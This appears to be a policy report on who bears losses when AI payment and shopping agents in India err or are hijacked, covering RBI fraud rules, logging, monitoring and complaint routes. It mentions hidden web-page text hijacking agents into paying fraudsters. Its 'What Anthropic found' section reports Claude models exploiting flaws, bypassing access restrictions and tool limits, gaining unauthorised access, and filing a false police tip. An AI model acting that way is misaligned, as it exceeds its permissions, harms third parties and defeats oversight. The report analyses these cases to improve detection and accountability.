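This view would be hard on shops. The grocer received a precise order for 40 kg and had no way to know that the user's request to the agent was vague. If vagueness cancelled the contract, users could return any purchase they regretted by pointing to their own careless wording. The vagueness matters more between the user and the deployer, because a well-designed agent would ask how much rice the user wanted before buying an unusual amount.

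### Should India change the law?

Mondaq's *Enterprise AI oversight* says the Contract Act and the Information Technology Act are generally considered adequate for businesses' use of AI, because the law attributes the software's actions to people and companies. Patel also thinks the Contract Act may be adequate for the first generation of agents, but perhaps not for agents that negotiate with each other.

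The rice case partly supports defenders of existing law, since every version of it has a plausible answer under that law. But that answer is hard to get in a dispute over ₹1,620, because the user needs evidence the deployer holds and has to argue points that no Indian court has settled. Defenders can reply that courts can shift the burden of proof, as the Supreme Court did in *Savita Garg*. Shifting the burden would help later users, but someone first has to bring a case that costs far more than the rice.

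Under **strict liability**, the deployer would pay for its agent's mistakes whether or not it was careless. The S&R Associates lawyers suggest that strict liability could apply where an agent creates known and unacceptable risks. India's securities regulator, SEBI, has already adopted something close to this by making stock exchanges and other firms it regulates solely responsible for the outputs of the AI tools they use, even if another company built them.

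Menon and colleagues object that SEBI's rule puts the blame on whichever company the investor can see, regardless of where the fault arose. Blycha and colleagues say that deployers will hesitate to offer agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk, and insurers are reportedly trying to exclude AI losses from companies' insurance policies.

These objections are serious when an agent could lose a company's entire advertising revenue. They are much weaker for household shopping, where the deployer can cap each order and spread the occasional refund across all its subscribers. The deployer can also negotiate with the developer, while the user cannot. A narrow rule for consumer purchases, with an exception for orders the user requested, would avoid most of the uncertainty.

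Menon and colleagues propose a fuller version of the graded liability in the government's AI guidelines, under which each company's responsibility depends on how much control it has over the system. They would add legal presumptions about causation and duties to disclose evidence, and they suggest considering limited protection for companies with approved certification.

This is fairer to companies than strict liability, because a developer would pay for a faulty model and a deployer for missing checks. But the user must first find out who controlled what, and users lack that information. Mondaq's *India's AI governance regime* (2026) argues that Indian law already holds deployers accountable for foreseeable harm on the basis of control, yet this has not made control easier to prove.

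Menon and colleagues would address this with the presumptions and disclosure duties, which would move much of that work to the companies. A simpler solution for small claims would be to let the user recover everything from the deployer, who would then divide the cost with the developer according to how much control each had.

**Legal personality for agents.** If the law made an agent a legal person, the agent could make contracts and users could sue it, which would give them one obvious defendant. Indian law already treats companies and Hindu deities as legal persons.

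Unlike a company, which has assets and directors, an agent with legal personality would have nothing unless somebody gave it money. A deployer could put all its risky business through agents that cannot pay damages. If a deployer ran thousands of copies of the same agent, it would also be hard to tell which legal person a user had dealt with. Patel opposes legal personality because it might only make things worse, and UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools without a will of their own.

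Supporters could answer that the law should require each agent to have insurance or a minimum fund. That would protect users, but the deployer and its insurer would provide the money, so the law could require the deployer to insure its agents instead. Blycha and colleagues suggest another alternative, a public register linking every agent to a responsible person or company. The Pune user would then know whom to sue for the rice, and no one would have to decide whether software can be a legal person.

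## Deciding who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong

A user who receives 40 kg of rice instead of 4 kg may have a claim against the deployer, but asking the bank for a refund is usually easier than suing. RBI's rules on customer liability determine when the bank must pay. RBI wrote them for fraud, so they protect users fairly well when a criminal takes the money but much less well when an agent makes a mistake.

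The rules change on 1 January 2027, and which version applies depends on the date of the payment. If the Pune agent pays a fraudster on 31 December 2026, the old rules apply to the loss even if the user complains in January.

### Payments made before 2027

The current rules come from RBI's circular *Customer Protection* (2017), which it consolidated into its directions for banks in 2025. They cover electronic payments that the customer did not authorise. The customer bears none of the loss if the bank was at fault. This is also true if the fault lay elsewhere in the system, for example with a telecom company, as long as the customer complains within three working days of the bank's alert.

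A customer who takes four to seven working days to complain bears at most ₹5,000, ₹10,000 or ₹25,000, depending on the type of account. After seven working days, the bank's own policy applies. Customers whose carelessness caused the loss bear any money lost before they tell the bank.

### What counts as fraud from January 2027

On 24 June 2026, RBI issued seven parallel sets of directions, one for each type of bank. The definitions below are from the *Third Amendment Directions* for rural co-operative banks (RBI, 2026). Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions*, a law firm's summary of the version for commercial banks, describes the same framework.

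A payment is a "fraudulent electronic banking transaction" if any of these is true:

- A third party made it with credentials obtained from the customer by fraud.
- The customer approved it under coercion or duress.
- The customer did not authorise it.

A fraudulent payment does not automatically entitle the customer to a refund. That depends on who was at fault.

| Who was at fault | RBI's examples | Who bears the loss |
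|---|---|---|
| The bank | Missing security systems or alerts; no 24-hour way to report fraud; failure to act on a report; system malfunctions, security breaches or internal fraud | The bank, whether or not the customer reports the payment |
| A third party | Faults "elsewhere in the system", such as at a UPI app, payment gateway or telecom company | The bank, if the customer reports within five calendar days of the payment; otherwise the bank's policy decides |
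| The customer | Giving a PIN to another person; ignoring a clear scam warning; downloading a malicious app; reporting late | The customer until they report the payment, less any compensation |

Once the customer has reported a fraudulent payment, the bank bears any later unauthorised loss. The bank must also prove that the customer is liable, as it did under the old rules.

The new directions do not define "authorised", although RBI's March draft of the *Third Amendment Directions* for local area banks (2026) did. The draft definition included payments by "a previously authorised third-party" registered with the bank, which might have covered a registered agent. The final text leaves unclear whether a user who lets an agent spend ₹15,000 a month has authorised every payment within that limit, or only payments that match their instructions.

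RBI's final definition also leaves out a group that the draft covered: customers "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer" who posed as a legitimate recipient. This matters for agents because a fake shop could fool them in the same way. *ELP IBC Update* (2026), a note by the law firm Economic Laws Practice, nevertheless lists impersonation among the frauds that the new definition covers. That is right when the impersonator threatens the victim, as in a "digital arrest", where fraudsters pose as police and demand money. It is doubtful when someone willingly pays a fake shop.

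### Deadlines, and where customers lose out

A bank has 45 calendar days from receiving a complaint to decide who is liable and answer the customer, or 60 days for a cross-border payment. Some summaries give 30 days because they describe the March draft, as TaxGuru's does.

| | Payments before 1 January 2027 | Payments from that date |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the bank's decision | 90 days | 45 days, or 60 for cross-border payments |
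| Time to report a third party's fault and owe nothing | Three working days from the bank's alert | Five calendar days from the payment |
| Slightly late report | Capped loss | The bank's policy decides |
| Provisional credit during the investigation | Within 10 working days | Within five calendar days, for credit cards only |
| Compensation for careless customers | None | Up to ₹25,000 |

The new rules are better for customers overall, but not on every point. A user who waits until the sixth day to report a loss that was a third party's fault no longer has a guaranteed cap on their share of it. The draft rules would have let these users claim compensation for small losses, but RBI dropped that provision too. For a UPI payment from a savings account, the user is no longer entitled to a provisional credit and may wait the full 45 days.

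When a bank does reverse a payment, it must backdate the refund to the day of the payment, so the customer loses no interest.

Counting the five days from the payment instead of the alert is awkward for people who use agents, because they may not know that a payment has happened. Banks must send a text message for payments above ₹500, but texts are optional for smaller ones. Banks must also email an alert for every payment if they have the customer's email address, but a user whose agent also manages their inbox might never see it.

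### Compensation for small losses

The new directions include a scheme to compensate people who lose money to fraud partly through their own negligence. It covers individuals, including sole proprietors, who lose up to ₹50,000. The victim must report the fraud within five calendar days, both to the bank and to the national cybercrime portal or helpline, and the bank must be satisfied that the loss is genuine. Each person can receive compensation only once in their lifetime, and the scheme covers only frauds that occur in 2027.

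The compensation is

C = the smaller of 0.85 × (G − R) and ₹25,000, if G ≤ ₹50,000

where G is the gross loss and R is any money recovered. The customer's bank pays the compensation and then claims most of it back from RBI and from the bank that received the stolen money. For domestic frauds where nobody recovers anything, the shares are:

| Loss | Compensation | RBI's share | Customer's bank | Recipient's bank | Left for the customer to bear |
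|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹12,000 | ₹10,200 | ₹7,800 | ₹1,200 | ₹1,200 | ₹1,800 |
| ₹29,412 | ₹25,000 | ₹19,118 | ₹2,941 | ₹2,941 | ₹4,412 |
| ₹50,000 | ₹25,000 | ₹19,118 | ₹2,941 | ₹2,941 | ₹25,000 |

When a loss reaches ₹29,412, 85% of it equals the ₹25,000 cap, so the customer bears every rupee lost above ₹29,412. In a cross-border fraud, the customer's bank also pays the recipient bank's share, so it pays ₹2,400 in total on a loss of ₹12,000.

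Someone who loses more than ₹50,000 gets nothing. The limit applies to the gross loss, so someone who loses ₹60,000 and recovers ₹20,000 also gets nothing, even though their net loss is ₹40,000.

If the bank recovers money after paying compensation, it recalculates the compensation. In RBI's example, a customer loses ₹40,000 and receives ₹25,000 in compensation. The bank then recovers ₹15,000, so the net loss falls to ₹25,000 and the compensation owed falls to ₹21,250. The customer gets ₹11,250 of the recovered money, and RBI and the two banks share the other ₹3,750. The customer bears ₹3,750 of the original loss.

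Nearly 65% of digital frauds involve less than ₹50,000, according to RBI's governor, as quoted by TaxGuru. The scheme should therefore cover many cases, but it misses some of the most damaging ones. Digital arrest scams led to over 21,900 complaints involving more than ₹647 crore between January and August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). That averages roughly ₹3 lakh per complaint, six times the scheme's ₹50,000 limit.

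RBI's large share makes the scheme cheap for banks. In its March draft, RBI (2026) planned to review the scheme after a year, aiming to raise the banks' share and reduce its own. The scheme might end before many people use payment agents.

### Five payments by an agent

RBI's definitions lead to very different results for an agent's mistakes.

| What happened | Is it a fraudulent transaction? | Who probably bears the loss |
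|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent pays a fraudster | Probably, though the bank could dispute it | The bank, if a third party was at fault and the user reports in time |
| An honest agent buys the wrong thing | Probably not | The user, unless the shop or deployer pays |
| The bank fails to enforce a spending cap | Yes, for the amount above the cap | The bank |
| A fraudster exploits an agent that has the user's PIN | Yes | The user until they report it, less any compensation |
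| A fault in the UPI app causes a payment | Yes | The bank, if the user reports in time |

Suppose the Pune agent is linked through UPI Circle, and hidden text on a web page makes it pay ₹4,000 to a fraudster posing as a merchant. Because the agent itself made the payment, the user has to argue that they never authorised it. If the fraudster had instead stolen the agent's credentials and made the payment directly, the case would be close to RBI's description of fraudulently obtained credentials.

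The bank could reasonably reply that the agent is the user's tool, so fooling the agent is the same as fooling the user, and RBI's definition excludes customers who are merely fooled. The user can answer that a customer who pays a fake shop has at least decided to pay that shop, whereas the Pune user never decided to make this payment. The user's argument seems stronger, because they authorised the agent to buy groceries and the fraudster wasn't selling any.

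The user must then show that this is a third-party breach, or at least resist the bank's claim that the user was negligent. RBI's list of third parties ends with "etc.", so it could include a deployer that failed to protect its agent from hidden instructions. This is easier to argue if NPCI has approved the agent's software. If the agent simply operates the user's phone, the bank can say that the deployer is not part of the payment system.

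When a user asks for 4 kg of rice and the agent mistakenly buys 40 kg, no criminal is involved and nobody has threatened the user. The user can only argue that they never authorised payment for the other 36 kg. The definition of a "fraudulent" transaction gives this argument some support, because it includes any payment the customer did not authorise, even if nobody committed fraud.

But the bank saw only a payment of ₹1,800 to a genuine merchant, from an agent the user had linked, within the user's limit. If authorisation depended on which groceries the agent bought, banks would have to settle every shopping dispute. The payment therefore probably counts as authorised, which puts it outside RBI's rules. The user would then have no right to a reversal or to an answer within 45 days, and the bank would not have to prove that the user was careless.

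The small-loss scheme doesn't help either, because it covers only fraudulent transactions. Oddly, a user who carelessly reveals a PIN to a fraudster and loses ₹1,620 can recover ₹1,377, but a careful user who loses the same amount because an agent misread a number gets nothing from the scheme. The careful user has to rely on the shop's goodwill or a consumer claim against the deployer.

Suppose the user limits the agent to ₹8,000 a month, but a fault at the bank lets it spend ₹12,000. The user authorised only the first ₹8,000. RBI's examples of bank negligence include system malfunctions that lead to unauthorised payments, so the bank should refund the other ₹4,000, however late the user notices. If the UPI app was responsible for enforcing the limit, the bank could call the failure a third-party breach, and the five-day deadline would apply.

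RBI's rules do not cover whether the user may keep ₹4,000 worth of groceries as well as the refund. The question rarely arises in fraud cases, because victims usually get nothing for their money.

Another RBI draft, from November 2026, would strengthen the user's position. It would let customers set transaction limits and treat a bank's failure to apply their chosen controls as negligence, according to Business Standard. RBI proposes to start in July 2027, according to MK's *RBI draft*. It is unclear whether a limit on a single agent would count as such a control.

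A user who gives an AI agent their PIN could be found negligent. RBI's examples of customer negligence include giving credentials to "another person". Software is not a person, but the list is only illustrative, and the bank could rely on the general duty to take reasonable care with a PIN. Suppose a fraudster takes over the agent and steals ₹12,000 on Monday, the user reports it on Tuesday, and the fraudster takes another ₹6,000 on Wednesday. If sharing the PIN was negligent, the user bears the ₹12,000, or ₹1,800 if they qualify for compensation, and the bank bears the ₹6,000 taken after the report.

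The negligence must also have caused the loss. If the fraudster breached the bank's own systems, the user's decision to share the PIN with an agent should not matter. If the agent used the PIN to buy the wrong thing, there was probably no fraudulent transaction.

Suppose the agent requests one payment of ₹450 and a fault in the UPI app sends it ten times. RBI explicitly counts UPI apps as third parties, so the bank must refund the nine extra payments, worth ₹4,050, if the user reports them within five days. Each payment is below ₹500, so the bank need not send a text message, and a user who checks the account once a week could miss the deadline. RBI's directions leave the bank to recover the money from the app company.

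This rule might also cover some honest mistakes. RBI treats a payment caused by a third-party breach as unauthorised. If the company behind the UPI app also ran the shopping agent, the user could argue that a mistaken order for 40 kg of rice resulted from a fault in the app. The same mistake by an independent deployer's agent would be much harder to classify as unauthorised. It makes little sense for a refund to depend on who runs the agent, since the user loses the same amount either way.

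### One-time passwords as proof

Economic Laws Practice describes two high court judgments on what a bank must prove. In *Subodh Korde v. HDFC Bank* (2026), a customer lost about ₹38 lakh in a SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal moves the victim's phone number to another SIM card and receives their one-time passwords. The customer had acted carefully and reported the fraud promptly. The Bombay High Court relied on the 2017 circular and ordered the bank to reimburse the customer. It held that the bank had to prove the customer had been negligent, and that it could not do so merely by showing that the system had generated or accepted a one-time password.

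In *Rakesh Totuka v. IDBI Bank* (2025), a customer lost about ₹38.93 lakh through several fraudulent online transfers. The bank argued that the customer might have been negligent but had no evidence of it, so the Rajasthan High Court upheld an order for a refund.

Both judgments help a user whose agent has been hijacked. A correct PIN does not show that the user was careless, only that someone or something entered it. But neither customer had chosen to let anyone else pay from the account. The Pune user did, and the bank can prove it from the record of the link. The dispute would then be about how much the user authorised, which neither court had to decide.

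The relevant evidence is spread among several companies.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN or one-time password log | The bank | The system received the right code | Who or what entered it |
| ID of the linked software | The agent's bank and the issuer bank | The payment came from the agent's profile | Why the agent paid |
| The user's instruction | The deployer | What the user asked for | Whether the agent followed it |
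| The web pages the agent read | The deployer, if it kept them | Whether hidden text misled the agent | Who wrote the text |
| The order | The shop | What the agent bought | Whether the user wanted it |

A bank with only the records in the first two rows cannot tell a hijacked agent from one that made a mistake. It needs the deployer's records, but it may have no contract that entitles it to them. The deployer may also be reluctant to share records that show its agent was at fault.

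It is not settled what happens when this evidence is missing. RBI requires the bank to prove "customer liability" in complaints involving fraudulent transactions. Economic Laws Practice reads this broadly, so that a bank refusing a refund must prove either that the customer was negligent or that the payment falls outside the protected categories. On that reading, the user benefits when records are missing. A bank could read the rule more narrowly and argue that the customer must first show the payment was fraudulent. The broad reading is fairer to users, who cannot inspect the agent, and fits RBI's requirement that the bank classify every complaint itself.

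RBI's final text also entitles customers to less evidence than the draft did. The draft required a bank that rejected a complaint to provide supporting details such as password, message and transaction logs. The final version requires the bank to give the reason and "supporting details, if any". For payments by agents, RBI could require banks to disclose at least the software's ID and the limits in force at the time, since banks already have both.

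### Four ways to divide the losses

Until NPCI publishes the liability terms of its planned agent protocol, there are four main options for handling losses that the current rules leave with the user.

**The issuer bank pays first.** This extends the existing approach to fraud. The user already knows the bank, and the bank has the money and a complaints process. In a recent case on digital arrest fraud, the Supreme Court pressed banks to compensate victims when the banks' poor checks contributed to the loss, according to Business Standard.

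Honest mistakes are different because the bank can't see the goods or improve the agent. It would also struggle to reject false claims from users who regret a purchase. If banks had to refund every honest mistake, many would probably refuse to link agents.

**The deployer pays first.** The deployer can prevent mistakes, for example by asking the user to confirm unusually large orders, and it has the records needed to check a claim. If it charges ₹99 a month, refunding one ₹1,620 mistake costs it more than 16 months of that user's fees. That gives it a strong reason to add the check but an equally strong reason to reject the claim, and RBI's 45-day deadline does not apply to deployers. A small or foreign deployer might also be unable to pay, or impossible to find.

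These two options could work together, with the bank refunding the user and then recovering the money from the deployer. To make this possible, NPCI could require deployers to accept the arrangement and share their records when they register an agent. That would not help users of unregistered agents.

**A pooled fund pays.** RBI's small-loss scheme already works somewhat like this, with contributions from RBI and the banks. A fund for agents' mistakes could collect a small fee on each payment an agent makes. If one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and loses ₹1,620, the fee would have to be about 16 paise, before administrative costs. If one in 100 goes wrong, the fee would be ₹16.20, which is a lot to add to a ₹380 bottle of oil. Nobody can set the fee sensibly until error rates are published.

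A fund would pay even if the deployer had gone out of business. But if every deployer paid a flat fee, careful deployers would subsidise careless ones. RBI's scheme has a similar weakness, because UPI apps and deployers pay nothing into it even when their software contributed to the fraud. Charging each deployer according to its agents' past mistakes would be better, though new deployers would have no record.

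**Insurance pays.** Compulsory insurance would make a deployer's promise of refunds more credible, and insurers could charge careless companies more. But insurers face the same lack of data, and software failures are harder to insure than car accidents, which mostly happen independently. One bad update can make thousands of agents order ten times too much rice on the same afternoon. A fund would have the same problem unless it held large reserves.

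Insurance cannot replace a rule on who is responsible for a loss, because a policy that covers the deployer's legal liability pays the user only if the deployer is liable.

Who should bear the loss depends on what went wrong. The bank should pay when it fails to enforce a limit, because it controls the limit. The deployer should pay when its agent departs from a clear instruction, but if the agent is registered, the bank should refund the user first. A fund is most useful as a backup for covering losses when the deployer cannot pay. The user should bear the loss when the agent reasonably followed a vague instruction, such as a request to buy "plenty of rice".

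## Monitoring and stopping agents, and hearing complaints

Nobody can divide a loss fairly without finding out what the agent did, and the deployer holds most of that evidence.

### What has to be recorded

Most disputes turn on six facts. UPI, Account Aggregator and ABDM each record some of them.

| Fact | UPI | Account Aggregator | ABDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | No | No | No |
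| What authority the user gave | Spending limits, block or mandate | Consent artefact | Consent artefact |
| Which agent and model version acted | The ID of linked software, but no model version | No | No |
| What steps the agent took | Payment requests only | Consent requests and transfers only | Consent requests and transfers only |
| What the agent read | No | Which statements moved, but not what software read them | Which records moved, but not what software read them |
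| What happened | Payee, amount and time | Delivery of the data | Delivery of the data |

An account aggregator must let customers see their past consents and which firms received their data. The Pune user could use these records to prove that four lenders got a year of bank statements, but not that the user had wanted only a table of interest rates.

The deployer has to record the rest. Noting the model version takes almost no effort, and it would show whether a fault began with a model update. The record of the agent's steps should come from the software's actual calls to shops and banks, because an agent asked afterwards why it bought something can give a plausible but wrong explanation.

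Recording what the agent read is harder. Proving that hidden text caused the oil purchase requires a copy of the page as the agent saw it, since the shop can delete the text the next day. But keeping every bank statement and prescription as well would create another copy of the user's most sensitive data. The deployer could instead keep public web pages in full and store only a digital fingerprint of each private document. If the bank later produced the statement, the fingerprint would confirm that the agent had read that version.

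Logs also have to be kept long enough to be used as evidence in complaints. CERT-In's 2022 directions require companies to keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days, and from May 2027 the data protection rules will require a year. A consumer has two years to bring a complaint, so a deployer could lawfully delete the evidence before the user files.

From May 2027, users can ask a deployer for a summary of the personal data it holds about them and what it has done with the data, which is less than a full log. CERT-In can demand logs only for cybersecurity purposes. Consumer commissions can order a company to produce documents, as a civil court can, so they are the most practical way for a user to get the deployer's records.

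### Alerts and fraud scores

For payments from January 2027, the RBI requires a bank's alert to give the amount, time, channel and payee, and a text alert to include a number the customer can text to object. The bank's systems must also record when the alert arrived and when the customer replied. These records will settle disputes over who knew what and when. But the alert for the rice order would show only that ₹1,800 went to the grocer, so the customer couldn't tell from it that the order was for 40 kg.

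Banks also look for fraud themselves. In 2024 a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) built MuleHunter.AI, which helps banks find the "mule" accounts that criminals use to receive stolen money. RBI has since worked on a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, which it says would give the paying bank a risk score for the recipient of each payment before the money moves.

The Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation, a not-for-profit company, now has this job. It dates from 16 October 2025, according to Construction World's *RBI Tightens Rules on Unauthorised Electronic Banking Fraud*. Its chief executive took over in February 2026, according to a press release on TaxTMI. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman described it to Parliament as a mechanism for sharing fraud intelligence and alerts in real time, as AMLEGALS's *Fighting Fraud with Fraud Intelligence* reports.

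Scoring the recipient should help when a fraudster hijacks an agent, because other banks may already have received complaints about the recipient even if the payment looks normal. Scoring would not help with the cooking oil, because a genuine grocer would have a good score.

RBI says account takeovers are now negligible and that in most frauds the customer sends the money. A criminal who hijacks an agent controls the payment, as in a takeover, but uses authority the customer gave the agent, as in the more common frauds.

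False alarms are another difficulty. A system that wrongly blocked one UPI payment in 10,000 would stop 82,400 a day at November's daily average of 824 million. A person whose payment fails can phone the bank, but an agent might try again, split the payment or go to another shop.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has seen its models get around obstacles in a similar way. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

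Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. For a payment agent, a bank's refusal could be such a restriction.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions forbade purchases, logins and "anything destructive" but not submitting forms, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

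Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. An ordinary spam filter therefore prevented most of the harm.

Anthropic had already been searching for more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model read and did) that found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found no further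 cases as severe. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the Philadelphia tip.

All these incidents happened in tests or internal use, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a shopping agent makes mistakes. Anthropic also judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact. The incidents are better evidence of how hard such mistakes are to detect, because Anthropic took months to find some of them even with complete transcripts and a capable model to read them. An Indian bank sees only payments, and a small deployer may never check what its agent did.

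A deployer can start by having people check a random sample of orders. If a fault affects a share *p* of orders, the chance that a sample of *n* orders contains no faulty one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 1,000 orders has a less than 1% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one order in 200, but about a 90% chance of missing one that occurs in one order in 10,000. Sampling is therefore good at finding common mistakes, but rare ones need automatic checks on particular acts, such as an unusually large order or a message to the police.

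### Stopping an agent

The Pune user can stop the agent's payments by unlinking it in the UPI app, but must separately cancel any reserved funds and mandates and withdraw any consents to share bank statements and health records. None of these steps cancels an order the agent has already placed.

The deployer could offer one convenient button that does all this, but the user should not have to rely on it, because an attacker who controls the deployer's system may be able to disable the button. The separate controls are slower but more dependable.

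Once a customer reports a fraudulent payment, the bank must act promptly to prevent more. If the agent is linked under its own ID, the bank can block the agent without stopping the user's other payments. But if the agent uses the user's PIN, the bank may have to block UPI on the whole account.

Stopping a faulty agent for everyone is harder. NPCI's circular on linked software lets participants withdraw a link immediately if they suspect tampering. An agent that misreads 4 kg as 40 kg may not have been tampered with, so a bank might hesitate to withdraw the link.

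Suspending an agent can also do harm. If NPCI stopped the Pune agent on the day the parent's blood pressure tablets were due, the parent might go without them. Whoever suspends an agent should make sure its users get a list of unfinished tasks, with medicines first.

### Reporting incidents

| Who reports | To whom | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and government bodies | CERT-In | Listed cyber incidents, including data breaches and attacks on payment or AI systems | Six hours after noticing |
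| Banks | RBI | Unusual cyber incidents | Two to six hours after detection |
| Data fiduciaries, from May 2027 | Data Protection Board and affected people | Personal data breaches | Without delay, with full details to the Board within 72 hours of becoming aware |

All these deadlines start when the organisation learns of the incident, so a company that searches harder for incidents will have more to report. In the Philadelphia case, a six-hour rule would have shortened the last nine days but not the 72 days before them.

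The false tip might not have been reportable in India anyway, because nobody broke into a system or leaked personal data. The same is true of the rice and cooking oil cases. Sending bank statements to four lenders is more likely to count as a data breach.

The government's AI guidelines recommended a national database of AI incidents, which could cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Reports to it would be more useful if deployers also had to look for mistakes regularly, for instance by checking a sample every week.

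### Where the Pune user can complain

| Route | Can it hear a complaint against the deployer? | Main time limits | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's bank | No | From January 2027, 45 days to decide a domestic fraud complaint | Reversal or compensation |
| UPI's online dispute system | No | For failed payments, reversal within one day for transfers and five for purchases | Reversal, plus ₹100 for each day of delay |
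| RBI Ombudsman | No | File within 90 days of the bank's last reply or its deadline, whichever is later | Order to the bank, with compensation |
| Data Protection Board, from May 2027 | Yes, about personal data | The company has up to 90 days to respond first; the Board then has six months, which it can extend | Orders and fines, but no compensation |
| Consumer commission | Yes, if the user paid for the agent | File within two years; decision due in three months, or five if goods need testing | Refund and compensation |
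| Civil court | Yes, except on matters within the Board's powers | Usually three years to file | Damages |

UPI's online dispute system compares the banks' messages and finds payments that left one account without reaching the other. It would find nothing wrong with the rice order, because the payment succeeded.

The Ombudsman is an RBI official who settles complaints against financial firms. The scheme in force since 1 July 2026 covers banks, larger finance companies, issuers of prepaid instruments and credit bureaus (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). Independent deployers and UPI app companies fall outside these groups. Account aggregators are finance companies, but the scheme excludes those with assets below ₹100 crore unless they take deposits.

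The scheme is useful if the dispute is really with the bank. Suppose a hijacked agent pays a fraudster on 10 January 2027 and the user complains to the bank on 12 January. The bank has until 26 February to decide. If it doesn't reply, the user can go to the Ombudsman from then until 27 May.

The bank must respond to the Ombudsman within 15 days, and if it doesn't, the Ombudsman can decide the case without its response. There is no limit on the amount in dispute. The Ombudsman can add up to ₹30 lakh for losses that follow from the bank's failure and up to ₹3 lakh for lost time, expenses and distress. The award lapses if the customer does not accept it within 30 days.

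Three of the scheme's rules work poorly for complaints about agents. The Ombudsman can demand documents only from regulated firms, and so cannot demand the deployer's logs. The Ombudsman may also reject a complaint that needs elaborate evidence, and deciding whether an agent was hijacked or made a mistake could easily need it. The user must file personally or through an authorised person who is not a lawyer, so an agent could draft the complaint but probably could not file it on its own authority.

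For the rice and the oil, the user should complain first to the deployer. India's e-commerce rules require companies that sell services online to have a grievance officer, who must acknowledge a complaint within 48 hours and resolve it within a month. If that fails, the user can go to their home district's consumer commission. Filing is free for purchases of up to ₹5 lakh, and the user does not need a lawyer. But commissions often miss their statutory deadlines, and an order against a foreign deployer with no assets in India may be hard to enforce.

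A user of a free agent would probably have to go to a civil court, which makes little sense for ₹1,620. If one fault affected thousands of paying users, they could ask the consumer commission for permission to complain as a group.

Complaints about the other mishaps would go to different bodies. The Data Protection Board could hear the one about the bank statements once its powers take effect. A consumer commission could hear claims against the pharmacy and the deployer over the discontinued medicine, but only a medical council could discipline the doctor. One afternoon's errands could therefore lead to complaints before three bodies, each needing part of the same log.

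The order of complaints can matter too, because the Ombudsman rejects a grievance that is already before a court or commission. A user with claims against both the bank and the deployer for the same loss should normally finish with the bank and the Ombudsman first, while keeping track of the two-year limit for consumer complaints.

### Agents run by the state

The routes above are for agents run by companies. Digi Doot, a proposal discussed at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, would give every citizen a personal agent. Hospitality Today's *Doot* (2026) describes a national design called Agent One, which would use Aadhaar, DigiLocker and UPI to handle online services for people who speak or type their requests. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure*, MIT professor Ramesh Raskar argued at the summit that personal agents for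 everyone could decentralise AI.

Such an agent could help someone who cannot read a government form. The white paper calls it citizen-owned, but ownership means little if the citizen cannot inspect the agent, move to another one or keep it running when an official wants it shut down. If a ministry operated the agent, the same government could write the rules for a pension, decide who qualifies and run the software meant to help people challenge a refusal.

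India's data protection law gives people less control over how the state uses their data than over how a company does. From May 2027, the state can use personal data to provide a benefit without fresh consent if the person once consented to its use for any state benefit, or if the data are in a database the government has designated. People cannot make the state erase their data. The central government can also exempt an agency from the law entirely, on grounds such as security and public order, though such an exemption would be hard to justify for a pension office.

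The constitution offers more protection. Article 14 forbids arbitrary state action, and the Supreme Court has long required officials to hear people before making decisions that seriously harm them. In *State Bank of India v. Rajesh Agarwal* (2023) it required banks to hear borrowers and give reasons before classifying their accounts as fraudulent. In *Kranti Associates v. Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010) it refused to accept "rubber-stamp reasons". The Right to Information Act also requires public authorities to give people the reasons for administrative decisions that affect them. Telling someone only that the system found them ineligible is unlikely to satisfy these duties.

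The government can reply that officials may sometimes act first and hear the person afterwards. That argument works for an emergency, but stopping a pension is rarely urgent. The government can also reply that software only flags cases for an official to decide, but that argument depends on whether the official really checks them.

### Wrongful exclusion from welfare

Automated systems in India have already stopped benefits by mistake. They were not AI agents in the sense used here, but they show what happens when the state relies on a database match or a fingerprint.

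Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to combine records from many departments and find households that did not qualify for subsidised food. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The system had apparently confused one widow's late husband, a rickshaw driver, with a car owner with a similar name.

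The state first described the cancelled cards as fraudulent. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered it to check them in the field. By July officials had reviewed 205,734 applications from people who wanted their cards back and found 15,471 (7.5%) eligible. The 7.5% is not an error rate for all the cancellations, because many households never reapplied.

The error rate was much higher among pensions that Haryana stopped based on its family database. Al Jazeera reported that 44,050 of 63,353 affected old-age pensioners, about 70%, later proved eligible. The state government said it had corrected most of the records and restarted the payments.

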